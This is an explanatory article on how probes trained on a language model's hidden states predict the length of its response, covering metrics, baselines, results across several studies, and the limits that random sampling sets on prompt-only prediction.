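# Predicting how long a language model's response will be from its hidden states

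## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model writes its response one token at a time, where each token is a word or part of a word. The response ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token (EOS), and its length usually isn't known until then. Small predictors that take the model's internal activations as input can estimate the length, both before the first token and during generation. Because this method needs direct access to the activations, most of the evidence comes from openly released models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

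Interpretability researchers and serving engineers both work on this, for different reasons. Interpretability researchers, who study what the activations inside a neural network represent, use length to test whether a model carries information about text it has not yet written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, treat it as one of several properties of a coming response that might show up early. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, are interested in whether a model has committed to a course of action before it starts to respond, which is a safety question. Serving engineers, who run models for many users at once, could use length predictions to keep short requests from waiting behind long ones. Each request occupies a GPU until its response ends, and its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that later tokens need, grows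 with every token. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, put this cache at 2.3 GB or more for a single 512-token sequence in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Tokens and the end of a response

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual kind, which contains common word segments such as "ing" and "pre", frequent whole words, and single characters, so that it can spell any text. Developers then add a few special tokens, including EOS. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta often used in length research, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that these tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English text, so a 200-token answer is roughly 790 characters long. The previous generation's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token,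 so it split the same text into about a quarter more tokens. Prediction errors measured in tokens are therefore not strictly comparable between models.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which ends the response. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a short answer one time and a long one the next.

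DiffusionGemma revises many positions of its response over a series of steps and marks the unused ones with padding tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) computes an expected length from the probabilities of those padding tokens. A model that writes strictly in order doesn't provide these probabilities, so its response length has to be predicted from less direct evidence, such as its hidden states.

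### From the prompt to a hidden state

Before the model writes anything, it processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. It turns each prompt token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, which mixes in information from other positions. In models that write left to right, a mask limits attention to the current token and those before it. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

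Because of the causal mask, only the last prompt token has hidden states that can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses this token's final-layer state to compute its probabilities for the first response token. This token's hidden states are therefore the obvious place to look for early information about the response. Each response token the model then processes adds one more hidden state per layer, which can draw on the prompt and the response so far.

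No step in this procedure sets the response's length. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the actual next token. The model receives information about each token's position, which shows how many tokens came before it but not how many will follow. In principle, the model could use a local rule to end its response, putting high probability on EOS whenever the text so far looks complete. Early hidden states would then not need to contain the response's length.

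There is an older argument that predicting EOS pushes a network to keep count of its position. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared small recurrent networks (an older design that carries one running state from token to token) trained on strings of nested brackets with and without EOS at the end. With EOS, the hidden states spread out according to position in the string; without it, they did so much less. On strings about ten times longer than those in training, the networks that had learned to predict EOS scored 0.60 to 0.68 at closing brackets correctly, against 0.86 to 0.98 for the others. However, these were tiny networks trained on an artificial language, and their states tracked distance from the start. This doesn't establish that a modern model's states also contain the distance to the end, so researchers have had to measure it.

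### Total length and remaining length

Let T be the total length of a response, the number of tokens in it when it is finished, with EOS counted as the last. After the model has written t tokens, the remaining length is

r_t = T − t.

Before writing starts, t is 0 and the remaining length equals the total length. When EOS appears, the remaining length is 0.

Prompt-only prediction estimates T once, from the prompt-end state. In-generation prediction repeatedly estimates r_t from the newest hidden state as the response grows. Serving papers call the first static and the second dynamic, and *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally. A static estimate is available early enough to decide which machine should take a request, but it cannot reflect what the model goes on to write. A dynamic estimate can, and adding t to it gives a revised forecast of the total, so a scheduler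 can react when a response turns out longer than expected.

### Probes

Both tasks usually use a probe, a small predictor that takes a model's hidden states as input. Researchers train the probe while keeping the model's parameters fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its pitfalls. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information but not that the model uses it, a pitfall that matters throughout this subject.

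A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds a hidden layer, which computes several weighted sums and typically sets the negative ones to zero, an operation called ReLU. The probe then combines the results. This lets the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, an MLP probe can subtract more from its prediction for a request for brevity when the prompt also asks for a story, while a linear probe must subtract the same amount either way. Shahout and colleagues use an MLP that takes the 4,096 numbers of one hidden state, reduces them to 512, and outputs a probability for each of ten length ranges between 0 and 512 tokens. It has about 2.1 million parameters,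 compared with 8 billion in the language model.

The choice between a linear probe and an MLP depends on what one wants to learn. Any linear probe is a special case of an MLP, so an MLP can extract at least as much from the same input, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out. But a more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), a study of digit prediction in four-layer models, found a pattern with an MLP probe but not with a linear one, and attributed this to the MLP partly solving the task. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a good estimate, but it makes the linear result better evidence of what the model represents.

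Training a length probe takes the following steps.

1. Run the model on several thousand prompts and let it write its responses.
2. Store the hidden states. For prompt-only prediction this means the prompt-end state; for in-generation prediction it means the state at every response token as well. Since no state depends on later tokens, one pass over the finished text reproduces the states that the model had while writing.
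3. Record the lengths. A finished response supplies one training example for the prompt-only task and as many as it has tokens for the in-generation task.
4. Fit the probe by adjusting its weights until its estimates come close to the recorded lengths.
5. Test it on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

Dong and colleagues train on 60% of their data, use 20% to choose among layers and probe sizes, and test on the remaining 20%. Merzouk and colleagues feed their linear probe the states of all layers at once, about 135,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, while GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has only 7,473 training prompts. With that many weights, a prompt-only probe could match its training examples almost exactly without learning anything general, so it needs to be tested on unseen prompts.

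Responses that reach a preset limit before EOS need separate treatment because their true length is unknown. Merzouk and colleagues drop them. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this removed 0.45% of Llama-3.1-8B's test responses on GSM8K but 31% on OpenThoughts-1k, a set of problems that call for long reasoning. The OpenThoughts-1k results therefore cover only responses that finished within the limit.

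### Measuring the error

The common metric is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference in tokens between the predicted and true lengths. A small MAE is easy to achieve when all responses in a dataset have nearly the same length, so the MAE alone is of little use for judging a predictor.

The constant-median baseline ignores the model's states and always predicts the median of the dataset. No other constant has a lower MAE, because moving the guess away from the median brings it closer to at most half of the true values and further from the rest. For total length, Merzouk and colleagues found that this baseline has an MAE of 58.7 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GSM8K and 212.2 on its responses to OpenThoughts-1k. A probe with an MAE of 60 tokens would therefore be slightly worse than the baseline on GSM8K but much better than it on OpenThoughts-1k. Merzouk and colleagues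 compute the median on the test data itself, which gives the baseline a small advantage over any probe.

Predictions made during generation need a second baseline, the countdown, which takes the prompt-only estimate and subtracts one for every token written, stopping at zero. It uses no hidden states from after the prompt.

Suppose someone asks for the colours of the Swedish flag and the model responds with four tokens: "Blue", "and", "yellow", EOS. Suppose also that the median remaining length over all positions in the dataset is 7, and that the prompt-only probe predicted a total length of 2. All the predictions below are invented.

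| Tokens written so far (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token written | none | Blue | and | yellow | |
| True remaining length | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant-median baseline | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Countdown baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| In-generation probe | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The constant is off by 3, 4, 5 and 6 tokens, an average of 4.5. The countdown starts from the prompt-only probe's underestimate, so it reaches zero with two tokens still to come. The in-generation probe starts from the same poor estimate but raises it after "Blue", which a countdown can never do. If a probe is more accurate than the constant, the hidden states contain some information about length. If it is also more accurate than the countdown, the states during generation contain information that the prompt-end estimate lacked. The prompt-only probe is scored separately at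 t = 0, where it is off by 2 tokens. The right comparison there is a constant equal to the median total length, which would be off by 8 if that median were 12.

Papers on in-generation prediction average MAE in different ways. Merzouk and colleagues give every token position equal weight, so longer responses count for more. Wen and colleagues average within each response and then across responses, so a ten-token reply counts as much as a thousand-token essay. For one response of 10 tokens with an average error of 5 and one of 1,000 tokens with an average error of 100, the first method gives an MAE of about 99 and the second gives 52.5. Dong and colleagues report correlations between predicted and true lengths instead of MAE. These correlations are high when a probe ranks responses correctly, even if its estimates are far off. Estimates that were always double the true length would have a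 perfect correlation but a very high MAE.

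## Can the total length be read from the model's state at the end of the prompt?

The total length can be read from the model's state at the end of the prompt, but only roughly. Merzouk and colleagues tested a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's prompt-end states for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The probe's predictions were off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. The responses averaged about 230 tokens, so the probe's average error was a little under a fifth of the average length. This study and an earlier one by Dong and colleagues are the main interpretability work on the question.

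### Chat models and base models

Dong and colleagues studied four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They also studied the base version of each, which had only learned to continue text, before further training on following requests. The prompts were general requests from the UltraChat and AlpacaEval datasets, such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the length of a model's response to a given prompt did not depend on chance.

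Each probe was an MLP that took the hidden state of a single layer as input. Dong and colleagues tried every layer and eleven probe sizes, from 1 to 1,024 hidden units, and averaged the results of the best combination over three training runs. They give the correlations between predicted and true lengths only in charts, but describe them in the text as strong for the chat models, with most predictions close to the true lengths, and weaker but still positive for the base models.

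Dong and colleagues take this to mean that a model needs further training before its states represent length well. That is plausible, since chat training shows a model many complete answers, each with a definite end. However, some of the gap could come from the prompts, which differed between the two groups of models. The chat models received only the request, while the base models first received two worked examples, each ending with the marker "[END OF RESPONSE]". A base model's response counted as finished when the model wrote the same marker, so the response's length depended partly on how well the model imitated the examples. The examples may also have pulled all its responses towards a similar length.

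Dong and colleagues also left base models out of their comparison of model sizes, because the smaller ones had little room for example prompts and the larger ones didn't follow instructions when given the same prompts. Merzouk and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and list base models as future work. The finding that base models' states contain less information about length therefore rests on one study with a confounded comparison.

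The reported correlations may also be somewhat higher than a test on prompt-end states alone would give. To get more training examples, Dong and colleagues cut responses off at random points, several tokens before the end, and added the states from those points to the dataset. They kept each original example and its shortened copies in the same part of the data, which implies that the test part contained shortened copies too. The end of a response may be easier to predict from a state late in the response than from one at the end of the prompt.

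The probes' accuracy at predicting response length stopped improving at around 16 hidden units, and accuracy didn't improve beyond 128 units for any of the six properties in the study. A 16-unit probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 66,000 weights, compared with 2.1 million in the probe that Shahout and colleagues built for scheduling. The 16-unit probe can use only 16 weighted sums of the state, so whatever it recovers about length must already be present in a fairly simple form. This result doesn't show whether a single weighted sum would be enough.

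### When the prompt fixes the length

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a linear probe can predict the total response length from the model's state at the end of the prompt. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of their seven datasets are artificial. In Count, the prompt asks the model to count from 0 to some number n and to write only the numbers. In Countdown, the model counts from n down to 0. Each of these two datasets has one prompt for every n from 0 to 300. If the model follows the instruction, the response length can be calculated exactly from n and the tokenizer.

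On Countdown, the probe's average error for Llama was 5.3 tokens, against 150.2 for a baseline that always guesses the median length. The baseline's error is about what we'd expect if Llama uses about two tokens per number, one for the number and one for the space. The lengths would then be spread evenly between almost 0 and about 600 tokens, and the median guess would be off by a quarter of that range on average, or 150 tokens. The probe's error for Llama was higher on Count, at 29.7 tokens. It isn't clear why, since the two tasks produce responses of the same length. Its errors for Mistral were larger on both tasks.

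The probe was trained and evaluated on the same 301 prompts, which weakens these results as evidence. A prompt-end state depends only on the model and the prompt, so the probe was tested on exactly the states it had trained on. The counting tasks show that the method can recover a length that the prompt determines, but they don't show that it would work for numbers absent from the training prompts. The probe is unlikely to have simply memorised the prompts, though, because perfect memorisation would have brought its errors close to zero.

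### Ordinary questions

The other five datasets contain questions in natural language, and the evaluation on these used new prompts. They are GSM8K, OpenThoughts-1k, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions requiring reasoning) and TriviaQA (factual questions). The table gives the MAE of the probe and of the constant-median baseline in tokens, with their ratio in brackets. A ratio of 1 would mean that the probe was no better than the baseline.

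| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 29.7 / 150.2 (0.20) | 31.2 / 147.7 (0.21) | 135.1 / 263.2 (0.51) |
| Countdown | 5.3 / 150.2 (0.04) | 8.4 / 150.6 (0.06) | 35.9 / 265.1 (0.14) |
| GSM8K | 42.3 / 58.7 (0.72) | 80.5 / 116.2 (0.69) | 74.9 / 84.8 (0.88) |
| MATH | 115.3 / 166.3 (0.69) | 132.1 / 194.1 (0.68) | 132.3 / 174.7 (0.76) |
| MMLU-Pro | 117.2 / 204.2 (0.57) | 134.9 / 204.8 (0.66) | 131.5 / 196.2 (0.67) |
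| OpenThoughts-1k | 141.7 / 212.2 (0.67) | 199.1 / 272.6 (0.73) | 165.4 / 195.8 (0.84) |
| TriviaQA | 44.2 / 57.9 (0.76) | 110.8 / 160.6 (0.69) | not run |

The probe had a lower error than the constant-guess baseline in all 20 cases. On the natural-language datasets, its error was between 12% and 43% lower. For Llama on GSM8K, it was 28% lower. Retraining the probe with different random seeds changed the error by less than one token.

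The probe's 28% error can't fall to zero, because these models generated their tokens by random sampling, and an estimate made from the prompt alone can't take the later samples into account. The next section looks at how much of the error this randomness accounts for. The probe is also at a slight disadvantage because it was trained to minimise squared error, which pulls its estimates towards the mean, but is scored on absolute error, for which the median is best. In a dataset with a few very long responses, the mean lies above the median.

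However, on GSM8K, a regression on just the prompt's length and words achieves about half of the improvement, so not all of the improvement is evidence that the model plans its length. Excluding responses that reached the 1,024-token limit also affects datasets other than OpenThoughts-1k. It removed 14% of Llama's test responses on MMLU-Pro and 16% on MATH, so the table doesn't show how well the probe would predict the length of the longest responses in those datasets.

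The ratio can be much lower under other conditions. *Jumping the Line* (2026), a study of scheduling attacks, trained an MLP probe on Llama-8B's greedy responses to 2,000 requests from Alpaca, a collection of short, varied instructions. It reports an MAE of 48.8 tokens on 500 new requests, against 174.3 for the constant median, a ratio of 0.28. This test differs from the GSM8K test in several ways. The probe is nonlinear, greedy decoding removes the random variation, and a 512-token cap limits how large an error can be. The prompts probably matter too, since it is easier to tell a request for an essay from a request for a single word than to tell which of two arithmetic problems needs the longer solution.

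### What a linear result adds

A linear probe uses only one direction in the space of hidden states, given by its weight vector w. Moving a state along w changes the probe's estimate in proportion to the distance moved, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the estimate unchanged. An MLP's success doesn't identify a single direction like this, because the effect of a change on its estimate depends on the rest of the state.

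It matters whether the length is stored along one direction, for two reasons. First, the model's own layers also start by taking weighted sums of their input, so a later layer could in principle read a length stored this way in a single step. If extracting the length took a complicated calculation, the model would have to do that calculation too before it could use the result. Second, researchers can add the direction w to the hidden states while the model writes and check whether the responses get longer.

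A linear probe's success still doesn't prove that the model represents length itself. Suppose a hidden state contains one feature for "this is a request for a story" and another for "the user wants a brief answer". A linear probe can estimate length reasonably well by giving the first a positive weight and the second a negative one, even if the model never combines the two. Merzouk and colleagues' probe also takes the states of all of Llama's layers at once, and no single layer has access to all of them while the model runs.

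Two other studies avoid this last problem by fitting a linear probe to one layer at a time. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. From the last position of the prompt, they predicted the number of reasoning tokens, not the total length. They used Lasso regression, which limits the fitting of noise by penalizing the total size of the weights and setting many of them to zero. On held-out MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual counts exceeded 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and was generally higher in deeper layers. Most of these models belong to the Qwen family, but one based on Llama-8B had nearly the same correlation, about 0.85.

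Yan, Zhong and Li (2026), in *LEAP*, built a linear probe for a serving system. It uses the prompt-end state from one late layer to predict the square root of the length, which the system squares to get an estimate in tokens. The square root keeps a few very long responses from dominating the training. The probe therefore finds a single direction for the square root of the length rather than the length itself, but this doesn't change how it ranks the responses. They tested it on Alpaca and on two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and LMSYS. Each cell gives the MAE in tokens, followed by the Spearman correlation.

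| Model | Alpaca | ShareGPT | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.5 (0.955) | 171.6 (0.900) | 127.5 (0.932) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 (0.942) | 145.7 (0.850) | 105.0 (0.922) |
| Mistral-7B | 65.4 (0.931) | 143.9 (0.784) | 106.9 (0.896) |

This is good independent support for the claim that a linear probe is enough, because the researchers wanted a predictor that used little compute and had no stake in what the model represents.

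### Correlation and error in tokens

In the table from Yan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B has the largest error of the three models on all three datasets, but also the highest correlation. These results seem contradictory, because its lengths are the hardest to predict judging by error and the easiest judging by correlation.

Both results are right because the two metrics measure different things. The Spearman correlation depends only on how well the probe ranks the responses by length, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The MAE tends to grow when the responses are longer and vary more in length. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-8B's response lengths differ more from prompt to prompt, which makes its responses easier to rank but the probe's errors larger in tokens.

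Models differ a great deal in how much they write. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, gave several models the same 300 ShareGPT prompts. Responses averaged 555 tokens for Llama3-8B, 908 for Qwen3-32B and 1,443 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Shi, Yan and colleagues also note that the same type of predictor can have an MAE of about 80 tokens with one model and benchmark and more than 150 with another, so MAEs from different studies can't be compared directly.

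The best measure depends on the purpose. A scheduler that runs the shortest request first mainly needs to rank requests correctly by length, while a system that reserves memory for a response needs an estimate in tokens. The correlation and the ratio of the MAE to the baseline's MAE are most useful for studying what a hidden state contains, because neither depends directly on how long the responses are.

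It is possible to convert roughly between these two. If the lengths and the errors both followed a bell curve, a well-fitted probe whose predictions had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of r with the true lengths would have

MAE of the probe / MAE of the constant = √(1 − r²).

Sheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 for one of their models, which would correspond to a ratio of about 0.54, so the probe's error would still be more than half the constant's. Conversely, the ratio of 0.72 for Llama on GSM8K would correspond to a correlation of about 0.69, and the best natural-language ratio, 0.57, to about 0.82. These conversions are only approximate because real lengths are skewed. But they show that the studies' results are closer than they first appear, since a correlation above 0.8 sounds far more impressive than an error of 0.57 times the baseline's.

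Correlations depend on the mix of prompts. If a dataset contains both one-line answers and long essays, a probe can reach a high correlation just by telling the two kinds of request apart. This may be why all three models in the table have their highest correlation on Alpaca. A probe with a high correlation on general requests may therefore predict length much less accurately among prompts of a single kind.

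### Larger and newer models

Dong and colleagues compared ten chat models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes predicted length better for the larger models, but a larger model from one family didn't necessarily give better predictions than a smaller one from another. Something besides size therefore matters, such as architecture or training.

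Even the trend within families has more than one possible explanation. Larger models may represent the coming response better, but they also have larger hidden states, which give the probe more numbers to use. Llama-3-70B's hidden states hold 8,192 numbers, twice as many as those of the 8B version. Each probe also predicts the lengths of its own model's responses. If larger models respond more regularly, their response lengths would be easier to predict even if their hidden states represented length no better.

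Merzouk and colleagues tested a linear probe on one larger model, Qwen3-32B, using GSM8K. The probe's error was 49.5 tokens and the baseline's was 69.9, a ratio of 0.71, which is practically the same as the 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B. This confirms that a linear probe also works at 32 billion parameters. It neither supports nor contradicts the trend that Dong and colleagues found, because the probe was trained only once and the two models come from different families. Shi and colleagues trained a small MLP on the prompt's hidden states from the same Qwen3-32B on ShareGPT, and its error came close to the lowest that random sampling allows.

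The evidence for still larger models is indirect. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, wanted to predict what a request would cost before choosing which model to send it to. Their candidates included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They ran each prompt through a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which they call the scout, and trained a linear probe for each candidate on the scout's hidden states instead of the candidate's own. Each probe used the states at the last prompt token and averages over the whole prompt, from eight layers. It predicted the logarithm of the response length, a sensible choice because lengths vary so much. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, a single model's 90th-percentile response length was between 11 and 121 times its 10th-percentile length.

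On LiveCodeBench, the probes explained 71 to 75% of the variation in log length. This is a correlation of about 0.85, similar to what Sheng and colleagues found with the reasoning models' own states. The response lengths of recent reasoning models can therefore be predicted from the prompt, at least for some kinds of task. Since a different model's states are enough to predict them, much of the information must concern the problem rather than the model that will answer it. A scout with 0.6 billion parameters predicted length less well, but the routing system saved about as much money with a scout of 1.7 billion parameters as with one of 14 billion.

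The same method did far worse on MMLU-Pro. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the probe accounted for 26% of the variation in log length, while Milios and Pal estimate that a perfect predictor of each question's expected length would account for 92%. The probe therefore missed most of what the prompt determines about length. The scout's states may not contain this information, or a linear probe may not be able to extract it. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own prompt-end states would help decide between these explanations.

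## How far does the prompt settle the length?

When a model samples its tokens at random, the prompt determines only how likely each length is. Responses to the same prompt vary in length, but a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt gives the same estimate every time, so no predictor that uses only the prompt can be right about all of them.

Part of a prompt-only probe's error is therefore unavoidable, and we can't judge the probe without knowing how large that part is. Merzouk and colleagues found an error of 42.3 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. That would be a poor result if a perfect prompt-only predictor had an error of 5 tokens, but an excellent one if its error were 40.

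### A chain of stopping chances

Let h_t be the chance that the model produces EOS at step t, given that it hasn't done so before. For a response to have exactly t tokens, counting EOS, the model must carry on at each of the first t − 1 steps and then stop:

P(T = t) = h_t × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_{t−1}).

For example, if the chances of stopping at the first three steps are 10%, 20% and 50%, the chance of a three-token response is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

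By step t the model could have written many different texts, and the probability of EOS depends on which one it wrote. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) defines the stopping chance h_t as the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the model is to write each text. It also proves that a transformer sampling from its full probabilities eventually stops with probability 1, so T is finite. For a given model and sampling method, the stopping chances depend only on the prompt. A perfect predictor that uses only the prompt could therefore compute every h_t and still not determine when a particular response will end.

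The simplest case is a stopping chance of 1% at every step. The mean length is then 1/0.01 = 100 tokens. The chance that the response has ended by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which passes one half at t = 69, so the median is 69. About one response in twenty ends within 5 tokens, and about one in twenty runs past 300. A predictor that knows this process exactly can do no better under absolute error than to guess 69 every time, and its MAE is still about 69 tokens. (Both numbers are close to 100 × ln 2, so they agree for any small constant chance.)

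In practice, the chance of stopping varies from token to token. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a complete answer. Suppose it is zero for the first 200 tokens and 10% at each step after that. The mean length is now 210 tokens, more than twice as long as before, but the best guess, 207, is off by only 6.6 tokens on average. The unavoidable error depends on how widely the plausible stopping points are spread.

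A model can also answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose half the responses are brief, with a 2% chance of stopping at each token, and half are detailed, with a 0.5% chance. The mean length is then 125 tokens and the median is 65, but one response in ten runs past about 320 tokens, roughly five times the median. If all responses had the same constant chance of stopping, that ratio would be about 3.3. The mixture has a longer tail because nearly all the responses still running after a few hundred tokens are detailed ones, which are less likely to stop at each token.

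In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the stopping rate varies between responses and can come arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of exceeding n tokens shrinks only as a power of n, far more slowly than with a constant rate. They also sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 LMSYS chat prompts. On average, the 90th-percentile length was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th-percentile length was 10.8 times the median. An exponential curve, which a constant stopping rate would produce, fit the lengths acceptably for only 10.7% of the prompts.

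### The best single guess

Since we can't know in advance which length will come up, we need a rule for choosing one number from the distribution of possible lengths as the prediction. The right rule depends on how we measure the error.

Under absolute error, the best guess for a prompt is its median length, for the same reason that the median is the best constant for a whole dataset. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, express this as a formula. Raising a guess from a tokens to a + 1 changes the average error by

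P(T ≤ a) − P(T > a) = 2 P(T ≤ a) − 1.

This is negative as long as fewer than half the responses have a tokens or fewer, and positive once more than half do.

For squared error, let μ be the mean length for the prompt and write T − a as (T − μ) + (μ − a). When we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears because T − μ averages to zero. What remains is

average of (T − a)² = variance of T + (μ − a)².

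The predictor does not affect the variance, and the second term is zero only when a equals μ, so the best guess is now the mean.

When a few responses are much longer than the rest, the mean length can be far above the median. For example, five responses of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 620 tokens have a median of 100 and a mean of 200. Guessing the median for every response gives an average absolute error of 112 tokens, while guessing the mean gives 168. The mean does better under squared error, with an average of 44,200 compared with 54,200 for the median. If the longest response grew to 1,120 tokens, the mean would rise to 300 and the median would stay at 100. A probe trained on squared error can therefore overestimate the length of nearly every response because of a few very long ones.

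Guessing the mean instead of the median doesn't always add that much error. With the constant 1% stopping chance, it raises the MAE from 69 tokens to 73.

### How much responses to the same prompt vary

Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.) The prompts came from GSM8K, the short programming problems of MBPP, the long documents of LongBench, and LMSYS chats. For each prompt, they computed the average distance of the 16 lengths from their median. This within-prompt spread is roughly the error that would remain if a predictor always gave the prompt's exact median length. The table gives the spread in tokens for the median prompt and as an average over the test prompts.

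| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, median prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama-3-8B, median prompt | Llama-3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.8 | 32.9 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| MBPP | 21.7 | 25.2 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| LongBench | 42.9 | 57.2 | 38.0 | 56.4 |
| LMSYS chat | 35.3 | 56.1 | 33.4 | 45.7 |

The typical spread was between 11.5% and 18.2% of the prompt's median length. The averages are higher than the medians because response length varies far more for some prompts than for others. For one chat prompt in ten, Qwen's spread was above 136 tokens. For about 300 of some 11,600 prompts, Qwen gave 16 responses of exactly the same length.

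Wang and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of a few prompts to look at the tails of the length distribution. In the six examples they show, the longest response was 2.0 to 4.0 times as long as the median. They picked these prompts as illustrations, so the ratios are weak evidence of how common such tails are.

*CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) covers many more models. Its public dataset has the lengths of ten responses per prompt from 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on seven collections of instructions and programming problems. The standard deviation of the ten lengths averaged between 7% and 45% of their mean, depending on the model and the collection. The variation tended to be largest on programming problems. No model consistently gave the longest responses, and which of two models gave the longer one could change from prompt to prompt. A length distribution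 measured on one model is therefore a poor substitute for another's.

Some responses in CASTILLO went wrong, typically by repeating the same text. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues flagged 956 of roughly 144,000 combinations of prompt and model. In each, at least one response hit the limit of 15,000 tokens, or the lengths varied wildly and included a very long response. Often only some of the ten responses to a prompt had gone wrong. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, accounted for over 40% of the flagged combinations. These combinations are rare, but the very long responses greatly raise their mean length. Nine responses of 300 tokens and one of 15,000 have a mean of 1,770 and a median of 300.

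These studies disagree about how much response length varies. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation averaged 109% of the mean, more than twice the highest value in CASTILLO. Wang and colleagues took their chat prompts from the same LMSYS collection but found a typical spread of less than a fifth of the median length. Part of the gap arises because 10 or 16 responses will often miss a rare long one, and part because an average over prompts is being compared with the value for a typical prompt. The setup probably matters too. In a separate test on 500 MBPP prompts, Wang and colleagues found that adding a fixed system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's request) usually made Qwen's responses shorter and often made their length less variable. The unavoidable error therefore depends on the whole setup, including the sampling method and the system prompt.

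Xu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *TailSieve*, compared the spread in length among responses to the same prompt with the differences between prompts. They trained two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts at each stage. For the 2B model, differences between prompts accounted for 64.8% of the total variance in length and random sampling for 26.1%, with the rest due to training. For the 4B model, the shares were 77.8% and 20.3%.

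At any single stage of training, the prompt would account for roughly 73% of the variance in the smaller model and 80% in the larger. These shares are slightly too high because averages over eight responses still contain some randomness. Based on these shares, a predictor that uses only the prompt could reach a correlation of at most about 0.86 to 0.89 in this setting. Milios and Pal's estimate that the prompt accounts for 92% of the variance in log length for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro suggests that this limit will differ in other settings.

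The ranking of prompts was more stable than the individual lengths. Xu and colleagues took the seven prompts with the longest average responses at one stage of the 2B model's training and compared each with the other 57 at the next stage. In 96% to 98% of these pairs, the prompt from the long group again had the longer average response.

### How close the GSM8K probe comes

To measure the unavoidable part of their probe's error, Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new responses to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test prompts, using the same settings as before (temperature 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8).

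Ten responses give only a rough estimate of a prompt's true median length, so the spread around it was computed in two ways. Measuring each length against the median of all ten gives 30.0 tokens, which is too low because each response helps determine the median it is compared with. Measuring each length against the median of the other nine gives 34.8 tokens, which is too high because the median of nine responses differs slightly from the true median. The true spread is between these two figures.

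The constant-median baseline had an error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe had an error of 42.3. If the floor is 34.8, a perfect prompt-only predictor would improve on the baseline by 23.9 tokens. The probe achieves 16.4 of those, or 69%, which is the figure Merzouk and colleagues give. With the lower floor of 30.0, the probe's share falls to 57%. The regression on the prompt's length and words achieves 34% with the 34.8 floor.

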